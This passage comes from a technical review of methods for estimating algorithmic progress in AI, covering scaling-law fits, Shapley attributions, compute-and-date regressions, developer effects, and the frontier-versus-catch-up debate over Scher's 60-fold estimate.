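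Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithmic progress in vision was mainly compute-augmenting. The central estimates support this, but the intervals for the compute and data rates overlap a great deal. The data rate could be zero or as high as the compute rate.

The data coefficients were hard to estimate. AlexNet and two well-known successors, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101, all used the same amount of training data, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of more images. When the researchers fitted the formula without further constraints, about 5% of the bootstrap samples gave unrealistic data coefficients. They therefore added priors that pull poorly measured coefficients towards zero. The priors were fairly wide, so the pull was probably modest.

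Data-augmenting progress raises a network's accuracy ceiling, so the network can reach the same accuracy with less compute. Even slow progress of this kind can save a lot of compute when the network is close to the ceiling. The paper estimates that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 84% halved every 5.4 months. Both times are shorter than the nine months for compute-augmenting progress alone because they include the compute saved by raising the ceiling.

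### The opposite result for language models

Ho and colleagues divided progress between parameters and data. In their preprint, data efficiency accounts for 94% of the combined growth rate.

The two studies' shares are not directly comparable, because "compute" in the vision study covers more than "parameters" does in the language study. If a new optimiser reaches the same performance in half as many passes through the same data, training compute halves while the dataset stays the same size. Under the vision formula, this is compute-augmenting progress. It would be data-augmenting under a language formula in which D is the number of tokens processed, but would not register as progress under Ho and colleagues' preferred formula, in which D is the size of the dataset.

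The language result also depends on the details of the fit. The table below shows the annual factors implied by the preprint's rounded coefficients.

| Version of the fit | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency | Combined doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 1.06 | 2.46 | 8.7 months |
| Irreducible loss estimated | 1.12 | 2.23 | 9.1 months |
| Correlated errors within each paper | 1.41 | 1.68 | 9.7 months |
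| Separate multiplier for transformers | 0.64 | 6.7 | 5.7 months |

In the specification with correlated errors, parameter efficiency accounts for 40% of the combined rate of progress. The specification with a multiplier for transformers implies that parameter efficiency falls by about a third every year, which is hard to believe. The combined doubling time also varies between specifications, but much less.

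In the preferred fit, the 95% intervals for the time coefficients on parameters and data both include zero. The combined rate is more precise because errors in the two coefficients tend to cancel. Bootstrap samples with a low coefficient for parameters tend to have a high one for data. The sum of the coefficients was positive in 95.2% of 1,000 samples.

Cross-validation can't determine the split either. The preferred formula's lowest average squared error was 0.0486, compared with 0.0487 for a formula with no progress in parameters, 0.0493 for one with no progress in data, and 0.0490 for one in which both penalties shrink by the same percentage each year. These differences are negligible given the noise in the data.

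Anson Ho wrote in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI that small changes to the optimisation setup sometimes reversed the result, so that most of the gain came from parameter efficiency. The estimate of overall compute efficiency seemed much more stable.

### Why the total is easier to estimate than the split

The problem is easiest to see in a simpler scaling law, in which the effects of parameters and data multiply:

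L = K/(N^α D^β)

Replacing N with N e^(at) and D with D e^(bt) gives

L = (K/(N^α D^β)) e^(−(αa + βb)t)

Time appears only once, multiplied by αa + βb, so the analyst can estimate only this weighted sum, however many models the dataset includes. If the exponents are equal, the sum determines a + b but not a and b individually.

The usual scaling law adds the two penalties instead, which makes it possible in principle to estimate a and b separately. Call the parameter penalty U and the data penalty V. Over a short time Δt, progress reduces the loss by about

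(αaU + βbV) Δt

If the ratio of U to V is the same in every model, the analyst again learns only one combination of a and b. Estimating a and b separately requires models with different ratios, such as small networks trained on a lot of text and large networks trained on little.

Models that help separate the two rates are rare because developers usually divide compute well between parameters and data. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when αU = βV, since otherwise shifting compute between parameters and data would lower it. At this optimum, algorithmic progress over an interval Δt reduces the loss by αU(a + b)Δt, which depends only on the sum of the two rates. Models trained near the optimum therefore provide good evidence about the sum but almost none about each rate separately.

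An invented example shows how small the differences can be. Both exponents are 0.05, close to those fitted by Ho and colleagues, and the irreducible loss is zero. In split A, parameter efficiency grows by a factor of 1.22 a year and data efficiency by 2.23. Split B swaps these factors. Both splits imply that effective compute doubles every 8.3 months. In the balanced model, the parameter and data penalties are 1.5 each. The lopsided model has a thousandth of the balanced model's parameters and a thousand times its data, so it uses the same training compute.

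| Model | Loss with the original methods | Loss after 3 years, split A | Loss after 3 years, split B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3.00 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| Lopsided | 3.18 | 3.00 | 2.91 |

Every split gives the same prediction for the balanced model, so that model can't help distinguish them. The lopsided model has a ratio of data to parameters that is a million times higher, but the predictions for it differ by only 0.09, while the typical prediction error in the language study was 0.22. An analyst would need about 25 models this lopsided for the difference to reach two standard errors, even if every other constant were known exactly.

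Economists face a similar problem with capital and labour. New technology can make machines more productive, workers more productive, or both. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, showed that economists can't separate these effects from the ease of replacing workers with machines unless they make assumptions about the production function, the formula that relates inputs to output. McAdam, Willman and Leon-Ledesma, in *Identifying the elasticity of substitution with biased technical change*, challenged the pessimistic reading of this result by using simulations to find conditions under which economists can estimate both the productivity effects and the ease of substitution.

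The additive scaling law is the kind of assumption Diamond and colleagues had in mind. It lets an analyst split progress into compute-augmenting and data-augmenting parts, but the result depends on whether the penalties have the assumed shape.

### Dividing a performance gain with Shapley values

Both studies also calculated how much of the improvement between two particular models came from each source. This is difficult because the contribution of one change depends on which other changes came first.

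Suppose an old model scores 60 points. More compute alone would raise its score to 70, better algorithms alone to 72, and both together to 78. If compute is added first, it contributes 10 points and algorithms contribute 8. If algorithms are added first, they contribute 12 points and compute contributes 6. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is the average contribution over all possible orders. Here it is 8 points for compute and 10 for algorithms, or 44% and 56% of the gain.

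Ho and colleagues applied this method to four changes, which have 24 possible orders. Between a recurrent network from 2012 and GPT-2 in 2019, they attributed the fall in predicted perplexity as follows:

- 42.9% to more parameters
- 32.5% to more data
- 2.8% to better parameter efficiency
- 21.8% to better data efficiency

Algorithmic progress therefore accounts for 24.6% of this improvement. This share can't be converted into an annual rate without knowing how much the other inputs grew. In the fitted formula, data efficiency improves at the same rate throughout the period, but it accounts for 35.9% of the gain between the 2012 network and an improved recurrent network from 2016, and only 4.3% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2. The second share is smaller because developers increased parameters and data so much in a single year.

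The share of growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms is another separate quantity. Ho and colleagues combine their 22,000-fold algorithmic gain from 2014 to 2023 with a roughly million-fold increase in physical compute, so algorithms account for about 42% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. Their Shapley shares for algorithms range from about 5% to 40%, depending on which two models are compared.

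In the vision study, algorithms account for between 25% and 71% of the gain in accuracy. Compute-augmenting progress contributes 4 to 11 times as much as data-augmenting progress. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, for example, the shares are 59.7% and 5.2%. Repeating the calculation with accuracy in logits barely changed the results. But these shares are Shapley values calculated from the same fitted coefficients as the annual rates, so they provide no independent evidence that the split is right.

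### Better data and better use of data

Data-augmenting progress could mean that developers have found better training text, or that their algorithms learn more from the same text. Suppose better text makes each token worth q of the old ones, and better algorithms multiply its value by u. A dataset of D tokens is then equivalent to quD of the old ones. The predicted loss depends on q and u only through their product, so q = 4 and u = 1 give the same prediction as q = 1 and u = 4.

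Better training text can have a large effect. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59, an improvement that would take nearly four years at the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, about 10% a year. Some of the improvement probably came from the similarity between the added text and the test.

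Better data can also look like better use of parameters. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained using the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If compute is proportional to parameters times data, the 33-fold saving in compute is the product of a factor of 1.7 from parameters and 20 from data. An analyst who ignored the small loss of performance would record progress of both kinds, although much of the gain came from BERT's outputs. Even if a dataset excludes distilled models, it may include models that developers trained on synthetic text without reporting it.

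Anson Ho notes that the large share for data efficiency in the language study fits the view that better data drives most progress, but he considers it weak evidence because the intervals are so wide. Researchers can measure q and u directly by changing the training text and the recipe separately, and they can use contests with a fixed data budget to see how much developers gain from better use of the same text.

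## Regressing capability scores on compute and date

Analysts can also regress downstream capability scores, instead of loss, on training compute and release date, so that the estimate includes gains from post-training. They then use the fitted regression to calculate how much compute a year of better methods replaces.

### The regression and the residual formula

The basic regression is

S = c + k ln C + bt

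S is a capability score without a floor or ceiling, such as a logit or an index that combines many tests. C is training compute, t is the release date in years, and c is a constant. The coefficient k is the rise in score when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The coefficient b is the rise in score from a year of better methods at fixed compute.

Suppose a new model matches one released a year earlier. Setting their scores equal gives

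k ln C_old = k ln C_new + b

so C_old/C_new = e^(b/k). The rate of progress is b/k in natural logarithms, and the annual factor is e^(b/k). If k is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 4.5 a year.

An analyst who already knows how capability responds to compute can use a shortcut. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats capability, Y, as a function of effective compute, AC. Let ε be the elasticity of Y to compute, meaning the percentage rise in Y when compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. A and C affect Y only through their product, so 1% more of either has the same effect:

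d ln Y/dt = ε (d ln A/dt + d ln C/dt)

Solving for algorithmic progress gives the residual formula:

d ln A/dt = (d ln Y/dt)/ε − d ln C/dt

The first term on the right is the growth in effective compute that would explain the rise in capability. If S is ln Y, then ε equals k and the formula gives the same answer as b/k.

Either way, the result depends heavily on k or ε, which should describe the effect of compute alone. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so simply comparing small and large models mixes the two effects.

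### Compute slopes within model families

Ho, Denain and colleagues dealt with this problem by using model families. A developer often trains several sizes of model with the same methods and data, so differences in capability within the family should come from compute. Their calculation used the combined capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and had four steps:

1. Plot capability against the logarithm of training compute within each family, and take the slope as k. Three of Meta's Llama families had enough data, with four models each, and the average slope was 0.168.
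2. For every model, subtract k ln C from its capability. The remainder measures the quality of its methods.
3. Take the models that were the most capable at their release, leaving out distilled ones, and fit a line to their remainders over time. The slope, b, was 0.297 a year.
4. Calculate e^(b/k), which is about 6.

The required compute therefore fell about 6-fold a year, but the result varies a great deal between families.

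| Family | k | b | Annual factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. It increases b, because more of the growth in capability is left for better methods to explain, and it makes each unit of b equivalent to more compute. The intervals in the table cover uncertainty in the trend over time but treat each family's k as known, although it is estimated from only four models. Even the full range of 1 to 50 is therefore too narrow.

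Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the low Llama 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they included distilled models, they could add a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and they estimated progress of about 5-fold a year.

### Why least squares gives about 20

Fitting k and b together by ordinary least squares, instead of taking k from model families, gave an annual factor of about 20, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. The fitted b was 0.37, which implies a k of about 0.12.

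A simplified trend shows why similar data can give such different answers. The family results are roughly consistent with frontier models gaining 0.6 capability units a year while their compute grew 5.8-fold a year, or 1.75 in natural logarithms. Any coefficients b on date and k on log compute that satisfy b + 1.75k = 0.6 fit that trend equally well.

| How the researchers estimated k | k | b implied by the trend | Implied annual factor | Published factor |
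|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares with date | 0.12 | 0.39 | 26 | 20 |
| Average within families | 0.168 | 0.31 | 6 | 6 |
| All models together, without date | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Least squares can separate k from b only if some models depart from the trend, as small recent ones do. Few models at the frontier do so, and their compute figures may be wrong. Random errors in recorded compute pull the fitted k towards zero, which raises the estimated rate. If a fifth of the variation in log compute among models of the same date were error, the fitted k would be a fifth too low. On this trend, a true factor of 6 would then be estimated as about 15.

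The method in the last row has the opposite bias, because it has no date term and so k includes some of the benefit of better methods. The same concern applies to the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use (6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each e-fold increase in compute), which comes from a regression across models.

The family average is the most defensible of the three because it holds methods fixed, though 12 Llama models are a small sample for estimating a general slope.

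### Time horizons as the capability measure

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* applies the residual formula to time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, so d ln Y/dt is 12 ln 2/7, or 1.19 a year.

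Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated the elasticity from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. They estimated the models' time horizons mostly from benchmark scores, and also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark. Compute explained 91% of the variation that the constants did not account for.

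They also corrected for how the developers had scaled the models. All sizes of Llama 3.1 trained on the same text, so the larger models differed only in having more parameters. For each model, the researchers used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the least compute that could reach the same loss. With the corrected Chinchilla constants and 15 trillion tokens, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters multiplies actual compute by 51 but this minimum compute by about 260. The adjustment therefore lowers the elasticity for Llama. It also improved the fit, to 95%.

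The paper gives an elasticity of 0.454, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8. It estimates d ln A/dt at 1.265 a year (95% interval 0.667 to 3.614), which is a factor of 3.5 a year (1.9 to 37).

The paper doesn't report the growth in compute, but its other figures imply about 1.35 natural log units a year, or 3.9-fold. Multiplying this by the 3.5-fold annual gain from algorithmic progress gives 13.7-fold annual growth in effective compute. The next table shows the rate recalculated with an elasticity 25% lower and 25% higher.

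| Elasticity | Annual growth in effective compute | Annual algorithmic factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 33-fold | 8.5 | 3.9 months |
| 0.454 | 13.7-fold | 3.5 | 6.6 months |
| 0.57 | 8.0-fold | 2.1 | 11.4 months |

At an elasticity of 0.88, physical compute would explain the whole trend, so the estimate of algorithmic progress would be zero. The estimate is less sensitive to compute growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses annual growth of 4.1-fold for notable models, which would lower the algorithmic factor only from 3.5 to 3.3.

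The estimate depends as much on the choice of period as on the elasticity. Ho, Denain and colleagues cite evidence that the doubling time of METR's horizon may have fallen from 7 months to 4 in 2024. With a 4-month doubling time and the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives a factor of 25 a year.

This is partly why the estimates of 3.5 and 6 support each other less than they seem to. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that a rise of one capability unit multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69. Their average k of 0.168 therefore corresponds to an elasticity of 0.62, well above the 0.454 that Whitfill and his co-authors used. With 0.62, Whitfill and his co-authors would have found a factor of only 1.8 a year. But capability also grew faster in the Rosetta Stone data, which mostly start in 2023, and the faster growth offsets the higher elasticity.

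### Separating shared progress from company advantages

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, added the developer's identity to the regression. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them from a public leaderboard of open models. Their measure of performance is the logit of the MMLU-Pro score after a correction for guessing:

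logit(score) = constant + β log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + error

The period effects compare models from three periods of 9 to 12 months. Ten large companies each have their own developer effect, and the other developers fall into three groups by the size of their models. An effect of δ logits is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β).

In a hypothetical example, developer B is ten times as efficient as developer A, and neither improves. A releases three models and B releases one in the first year, and these numbers are reversed in the second. The geometric mean of efficiency rises 3.2-fold because the mix of developers changed. A regression on compute and date alone would attribute this rise to algorithmic progress. Adding developer effects would reduce the estimated progress to zero, because the estimate would then depend only on changes within each developer's models.

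Mertens and colleagues found a period effect of 0.692 logits between the first and last periods, and a β of 0.789. Shared progress was therefore equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, which gives about 3.5-fold a year if progress was steady. However, the effect was already 0.702 in the middle period, so the regression shows no further shared progress after that.

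DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied among models from the same company. After the adjustment for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

Including these developer effects partly addresses Whitfill's objection that a regression on date assumes equal efficiency across developers. But each effect is fixed for the whole period. If one developer improves faster than the others, the difference goes into the error term, where it can bias the slope on compute. The developer effects also include access to better data and to large teacher models, so a developer that relies on distillation will look very efficient.

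The estimate of shared progress also leaves out company advantages, which a buyer of models would count as progress. The compute that major developers needed for a corrected score of 15% fell about 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, and company advantages contributed slightly more to that fall than shared progress did.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the highest scores that models typically reach at each level of pre-training compute, rather than the average scores. They fitted this upper boundary to earlier models and tested it on later ones. On four of six tasks, the share of later models above the boundary was within 2% of the expected share, which suggests little progress at fixed compute. On mathematics, the boundary kept rising. Mertens and colleagues also found faster shared progress on a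 mathematics test, where the total factor was 11 instead of 7.5.

### Missing compute figures

All three regressions need the training compute of commercial models, which developers often don't publish. Ho, Denain and colleagues and the time-horizon study both use Epoch AI's estimates and leave out models without one. Cunningham and colleagues note that training compute has been especially uncertain for models released since 2024, which matter most for estimating the current rate.

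An error in compute estimates that is the same percentage for every model doesn't affect the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, but an error that grows over time does. If the estimates are right for models from one year but half the true value for models from two years later, estimated annual growth in compute is too low by a factor of 1.4. The estimated annual gain from algorithms is then too high by the same factor, so a reported gain of 3.5 times per year should be 2.5.

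Mertens and colleagues filled gaps in the compute data for 16 models with estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks language models, and acknowledge that these are very uncertain. The estimates mainly affect their conclusions about the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is estimated at 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times the figure for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period. With that much compute, the regression predicts a much higher score than GPT-4.5 achieved. The regression attributes the shortfall to inefficiency specific to the model, equivalent to using compute 44 times less efficiently than Llama 2. An overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would produce the same result. Dropping all 16 models left the shared period effect at about 0.7 logits, so the 7.5-fold estimate depends much less on these figures.

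Compute estimates can be wrong even when they are based on published numbers. The study's figure for DeepSeek V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches 6ND with all 671 billion parameters. But the model uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, which gives 10^24.5 FLOP, or about 18 times less. The regression therefore makes DeepSeek V3 look much less efficient than it was.

Almost all of these estimates leave out post-training compute. The time-horizon and Rosetta Stone scores include the benefits of post-training, while C mostly covers the main training run. If post-training grew from 5% of the main run's compute to 50% over two years, the estimated annual algorithmic factor would be about 20% too high, and correcting for this would lower an estimate of 3.5 to 2.9. Mertens and colleagues avoided part of the problem by excluding reasoning models, but their estimate therefore omits an important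 recent improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a higher figure, 10-fold a year for pre-training and post-training together, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

### Whether one compute slope is enough

Each study applies one compute slope to models from many developers. The best support for this comes from the time-horizon study, in which a shared slope fitted both the Llama and Qwen families well. But the relationship between compute and capability levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If the slope is lower at the frontier than in these two families, the true rate of progress there is above 3.5-fold a year.

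Mertens and colleagues' results give more reason for doubt. The last column of the table below shows their period effects for each sample, converted into compute factors.

| Sample | Models | β | Period effect, first to last | Total compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2 |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7 |
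| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51 |

Among major developers, the slope for models with less compute is more than twice the slope for models with more, and the implied gain ranges from 1.7-fold to 51-fold. Some of this variation is noise. The period effects in the second and third rows are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and errors in the estimated compute of commercial models may have lowered the slope in the last row. Larger models may also have gained more from new methods, but this regression can't distinguish that effect from a badly measured slope.

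Mertens and colleagues also let the slope change between periods. The estimated slope rose from 0.642 to 0.802, but the increase was not statistically significant. Its standard error was 0.193, so the data are compatible with no change or with a slope that nearly doubled.

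## Choosing the sample: frontier models or all models

Two analysts using the same database can find very different rates of progress if one fits a line through every model and the other fits only the models that set records. The two fits measure different things, and each sample has its own bias.

### Average, catch-up and frontier progress

Average efficiency measures how much compute a typical model needs to reach a given level of performance. Its trend shows how quickly ordinary developers adopt better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted one trend to language models of very uneven quality, so the threefold annual gain they found is mostly a gain in average efficiency.

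Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the least compute anyone has used to reach a given level of capability. It shows how soon smaller developers will be able to afford a capability that only the richest have now. Epoch AI points out that if catch-up progress is fast enough, novices could train their own bioweapons-capable models shortly after the leading laboratories do.

Frontier progress is the gain in efficiency at the highest capability yet reached. It shows how much the leading models would improve if their developers had no more compute than before. It is the hardest kind of progress to measure because nobody has used old methods with as much compute as the largest modern training runs.

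An invented example shows how much the three measures can differ. In one year, three models reach a score of 50 with 100, 200 and 400 units of compute. The next year, three more reach it with 20, 200 and 400. The geometric mean of the compute used falls by a factor of 1.7, and the minimum falls by a factor of 5. The leading laboratory also reaches a record score of 60 that year, but it uses the previous year's method with ten times the compute, so algorithmic progress at the frontier is zero.

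Ho, Denain and colleagues compared two of these samples. They estimated that required compute fell 6-fold a year, based on the models that were most capable at release. When they instead used the models whose methods were most efficient at release, which is closer to catch-up progress, they estimated a 9-fold annual fall, with estimates ranging from 3 to 40.

### Scher's estimate of catch-up progress

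Aaron Scher estimated catch-up progress between 2023 and 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI.) The procedure had five steps:

1. Take training compute from Epoch AI's database, correct apparent errors, and keep only the models whose figures Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely".
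2. Take capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, using each model's highest reasoning setting.
3. For every fifth point on the index, find the first model to reach that level, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before.
4. Fit a line to the logarithm of these record-setters' compute against release date.
5. Combine the slopes from the different levels.

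Scher kept distilled models in the sample, while Ho, Denain and colleagues left them out of their main estimate. Scher argues that help from existing models is part of catch-up, because followers will normally use them to train new ones. Scher's compute counts omit the teacher model's training, so the result applies only to developers with access to a suitable teacher.

The table gives the results for five levels. For the last column, Scher removed one record-setter at a time and recalculated the records.

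| Index level | Models that reached it | Record-setters | Dates of first and last record | Annual factor | Range with one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 3 | March 2023, April 2024 | 70 | 1.2 to 10 million |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023, July 2025 | 8.6 | 7.8 to 33 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | December 2024, September 2025 | 17 | 14 to 26 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | January 2025, September 2025 | 17 | 8.5 to 17,000 |
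| 45 | 15 | 6 | February 2025, September 2025 | 30,000 | 3,300 to 210,000 |

The median of all twelve slopes is 1.21 orders of magnitude (16-fold) a year, which corresponds to a halving time of about 3 months. For the mean, Scher gave each level a subjective weight, with zero for the levels above 45. The weighted mean is 1.76 orders of magnitude (57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title) a year, which corresponds to a halving time of about 2 months.

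The mean depends heavily on level 45, which has 12% of the weight but contributes 30% of the weighted total. Without that level, the mean would be about 25-fold. Because the slopes are so uneven, the median is a better summary.

As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 47-fold a year. But the newer model reasons before answering and wrote about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests, so extra compute at inference offsets some of the saving in training.

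Scher's overall estimate, which also takes earlier studies into account, is 20-fold a year with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

### Objections to the estimate

A commenter on the post argued that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the results. They said the developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next models to match them looked like rapid progress. Grok 3 was the first model to reach level 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. Treating that difference as algorithmic progress would imply that training methods improved tenfold in a week, which is implausible.

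Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. The slope at level 45 was still about 3.5 orders of magnitude a year without Grok 3. The commenter accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the drop in the mean was large for removing one or two models.

The commenter also objected that the slopes have to be positive, so the method can't find that efficiency stayed the same or declined. This is because each new record-setter uses less compute than the last by definition. Even so, the results ranged from 1.2-fold to 19,400-fold a year with only the most reliable compute figures, and up to more than 10¹⁶-fold with all the figures. Scher replied that this is a reason to doubt any particular number, but that most of the slopes are still well above the threefold rate Scher had previously believed.

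That reply is only partly convincing, because a bias that affects every line would raise all the slopes together. Most lines rest on between two and eight record-setters, and several features of the method tend to make them steep:

- GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index and is the first model in the data at levels 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models had probably reached the lower levels with less compute, but they lacked a score or a compute figure.
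- Each line stops at the last record, so it ignores any later period without one. At level 10 the records end in April 2024, but the data run to December 2025. Spreading the same fall over the whole period would reduce the annual factor from 70 to between 5 and 6.
- The method selects models whose compute is underestimated. Errors in the figures for two small models had pushed an early version of the estimate to about 200-fold.

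Missing commercial models could bias the estimate in either direction. Scher suggests that OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first, perhaps with less compute, which would make that line less steep. The commenter expects that missing models usually lead to underestimates of progress, since some of them would have set later records.

The commenter also pointed out that newer models may have had more training aimed at benchmarks, and Scher agreed that this was an important limitation. They disagreed more about reasoning models. Scher counts them as algorithmic progress, while the commenter thinks they partly shift costs from training to inference.

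Scher's and the commenter's forecasts were closer to each other than their argument suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that within a year a model would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and the commenter predicted about a thirteenth.

### Direct comparisons in the Rosetta Stone paper

Ho, Denain and colleagues had already tried a similar method to check their main estimate. They grouped models into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide on their capability scale. In each band, they selected the first model and each later model that used less compute than all the models before it. They fitted a line if this gave them at least three models.

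The ten bands gave reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Neighbouring bands could give very different results. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave a 300-fold reduction and the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gave a 10-fold reduction, though they share two-thirds of their range.

The width of the bands explains some of this. At the average slope of capability on compute estimated within model families, 0.3 units corresponds to a 6-fold difference in compute. A first model near the top of a band and a later one near the bottom could therefore differ that much in compute without any change in methods.

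Short intervals are an even bigger problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that fivefold reduction as one month of progress gives an annual rate of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues give this example as a warning. The two companies were using different methods at the same time, so most of the gap comes from differences between developers rather than a month of progress.

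They also did the reverse, grouping models with similar compute (within a factor of √2 of a reference level) and measuring how quickly the best capability rose. The median was about 0.4 units a year, but the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6. At the same family slope, 0.4 units a year is equivalent to about 11-fold a year, close to the median from the capability bands. They consider both versions less reliable than their main method.

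Scher thinks these results were put in an appendix too quickly, because the main estimate relies on only 12 Llama models to measure the effect of compute. Direct comparisons avoid that measurement, but the larger sample does not make them precise, because only the few record-setting models affect each line.

### The minimum of a growing sample

The lowest value in a sample tends to fall as the sample grows, even if nothing else changes. Suppose methods never improve, and the compute needed for a fixed score is lognormally distributed across developers, with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude.

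| Models in the sample | Expected minimum, in orders of magnitude below the average | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 42 |

Increasing the sample from 10 models to 100 lowers the expected minimum by 0.48 orders of magnitude, a factor of 3. If the sample grew that much in a year, an analyst would report threefold annual progress when there was none. The effect is strongest at the start of a trend line, when each new model enlarges the sample by a greater proportion.

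This could be large enough to matter for Scher's estimate. At level 35, 30 models reached the threshold, and the fitted line falls by about 0.9 orders of magnitude between January and September 2025. If the standard deviation is 0.5 orders of magnitude, the expected minimum of 30 random draws is about 1.0 order of magnitude below the average, so the growing sample alone could produce the whole fall. The true spread may be larger, since Mertens and colleagues' 41-fold gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of efficiency implies a standard deviation of about 0.63 if the distribution is normal. But real models are not random draws, and many of those 30 had larger budgets because their developers were aiming well above level 35, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the measured fall is spurious.

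Part of the effect can be real. If some developers have more efficient training methods than others, the best of a hundred attempts will need less compute than the best of ten, and anyone who can copy it benefits. If the spread between models comes from errors in the compute figures, or if the database covers more of the existing models each year, the fall in compute is an artefact.

An analyst can test for this by repeatedly shuffling the release dates among the models that reached a given level and refitting the line. Shuffling removes any link between date and efficiency, but the sample still grows over time. The real slope is evidence of progress only if it is steeper than most of the shuffled ones. The analyst can also draw the same number of models from each period before taking the minimum.

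### What whole samples include

Fitting every model avoids the growing-sample effect, because an average does not drift as the sample gets larger. But most developers are not trying to reach a given score with the least training compute. Some train small models on far more text than the scaling law recommends, to reduce the compute needed to run them. Others specialise in one language or test an unusual design. A regression on every model uses them all as evidence of what the methods available at the time could do.

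The bias depends on how the mix of models in the sample changes. Suppose the best methods improve 3-fold in a year, while models that need ten times as much compute as the best go from none of the sample to half of it. The geometric mean of efficiency then falls by about 5%. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of progress, based on inference prices, fell for a similar reason when they added models that were not on the price-performance frontier.

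Analysts can at least report how much their estimates change with the choice of sample. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* prepares its data in four ways, one of which keeps only the models that outperformed every earlier release.

### Quantile regression and stochastic frontier analysis

Quantile regression is a compromise between the average and the record. Instead of the average score at each level of compute, it estimates a chosen percentile, such as the 90th:

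Q₀.₉(S) = c + k ln C + bt

The symbols mean the same as in the ordinary regression, and the annual factor is again e^(b/k). For the 90th percentile, the fit penalises a model one point above the line nine times as heavily as a model one point below it, so about a tenth of the models end up above the line. A percentile does not rise just because the sample grows, and a few extreme models have little influence on it. But estimating it takes a lot of data, since in a sample of 50 only about five models lie above the 90th percentile.

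Zhang and colleagues used quantile regression to estimate their upper boundaries, which they set at the 98th percentile of scores from thousands of language models. Many of these models were post-trained versions of the same base models, so there were far fewer independent training recipes. The paper's main fits do not include a date term.

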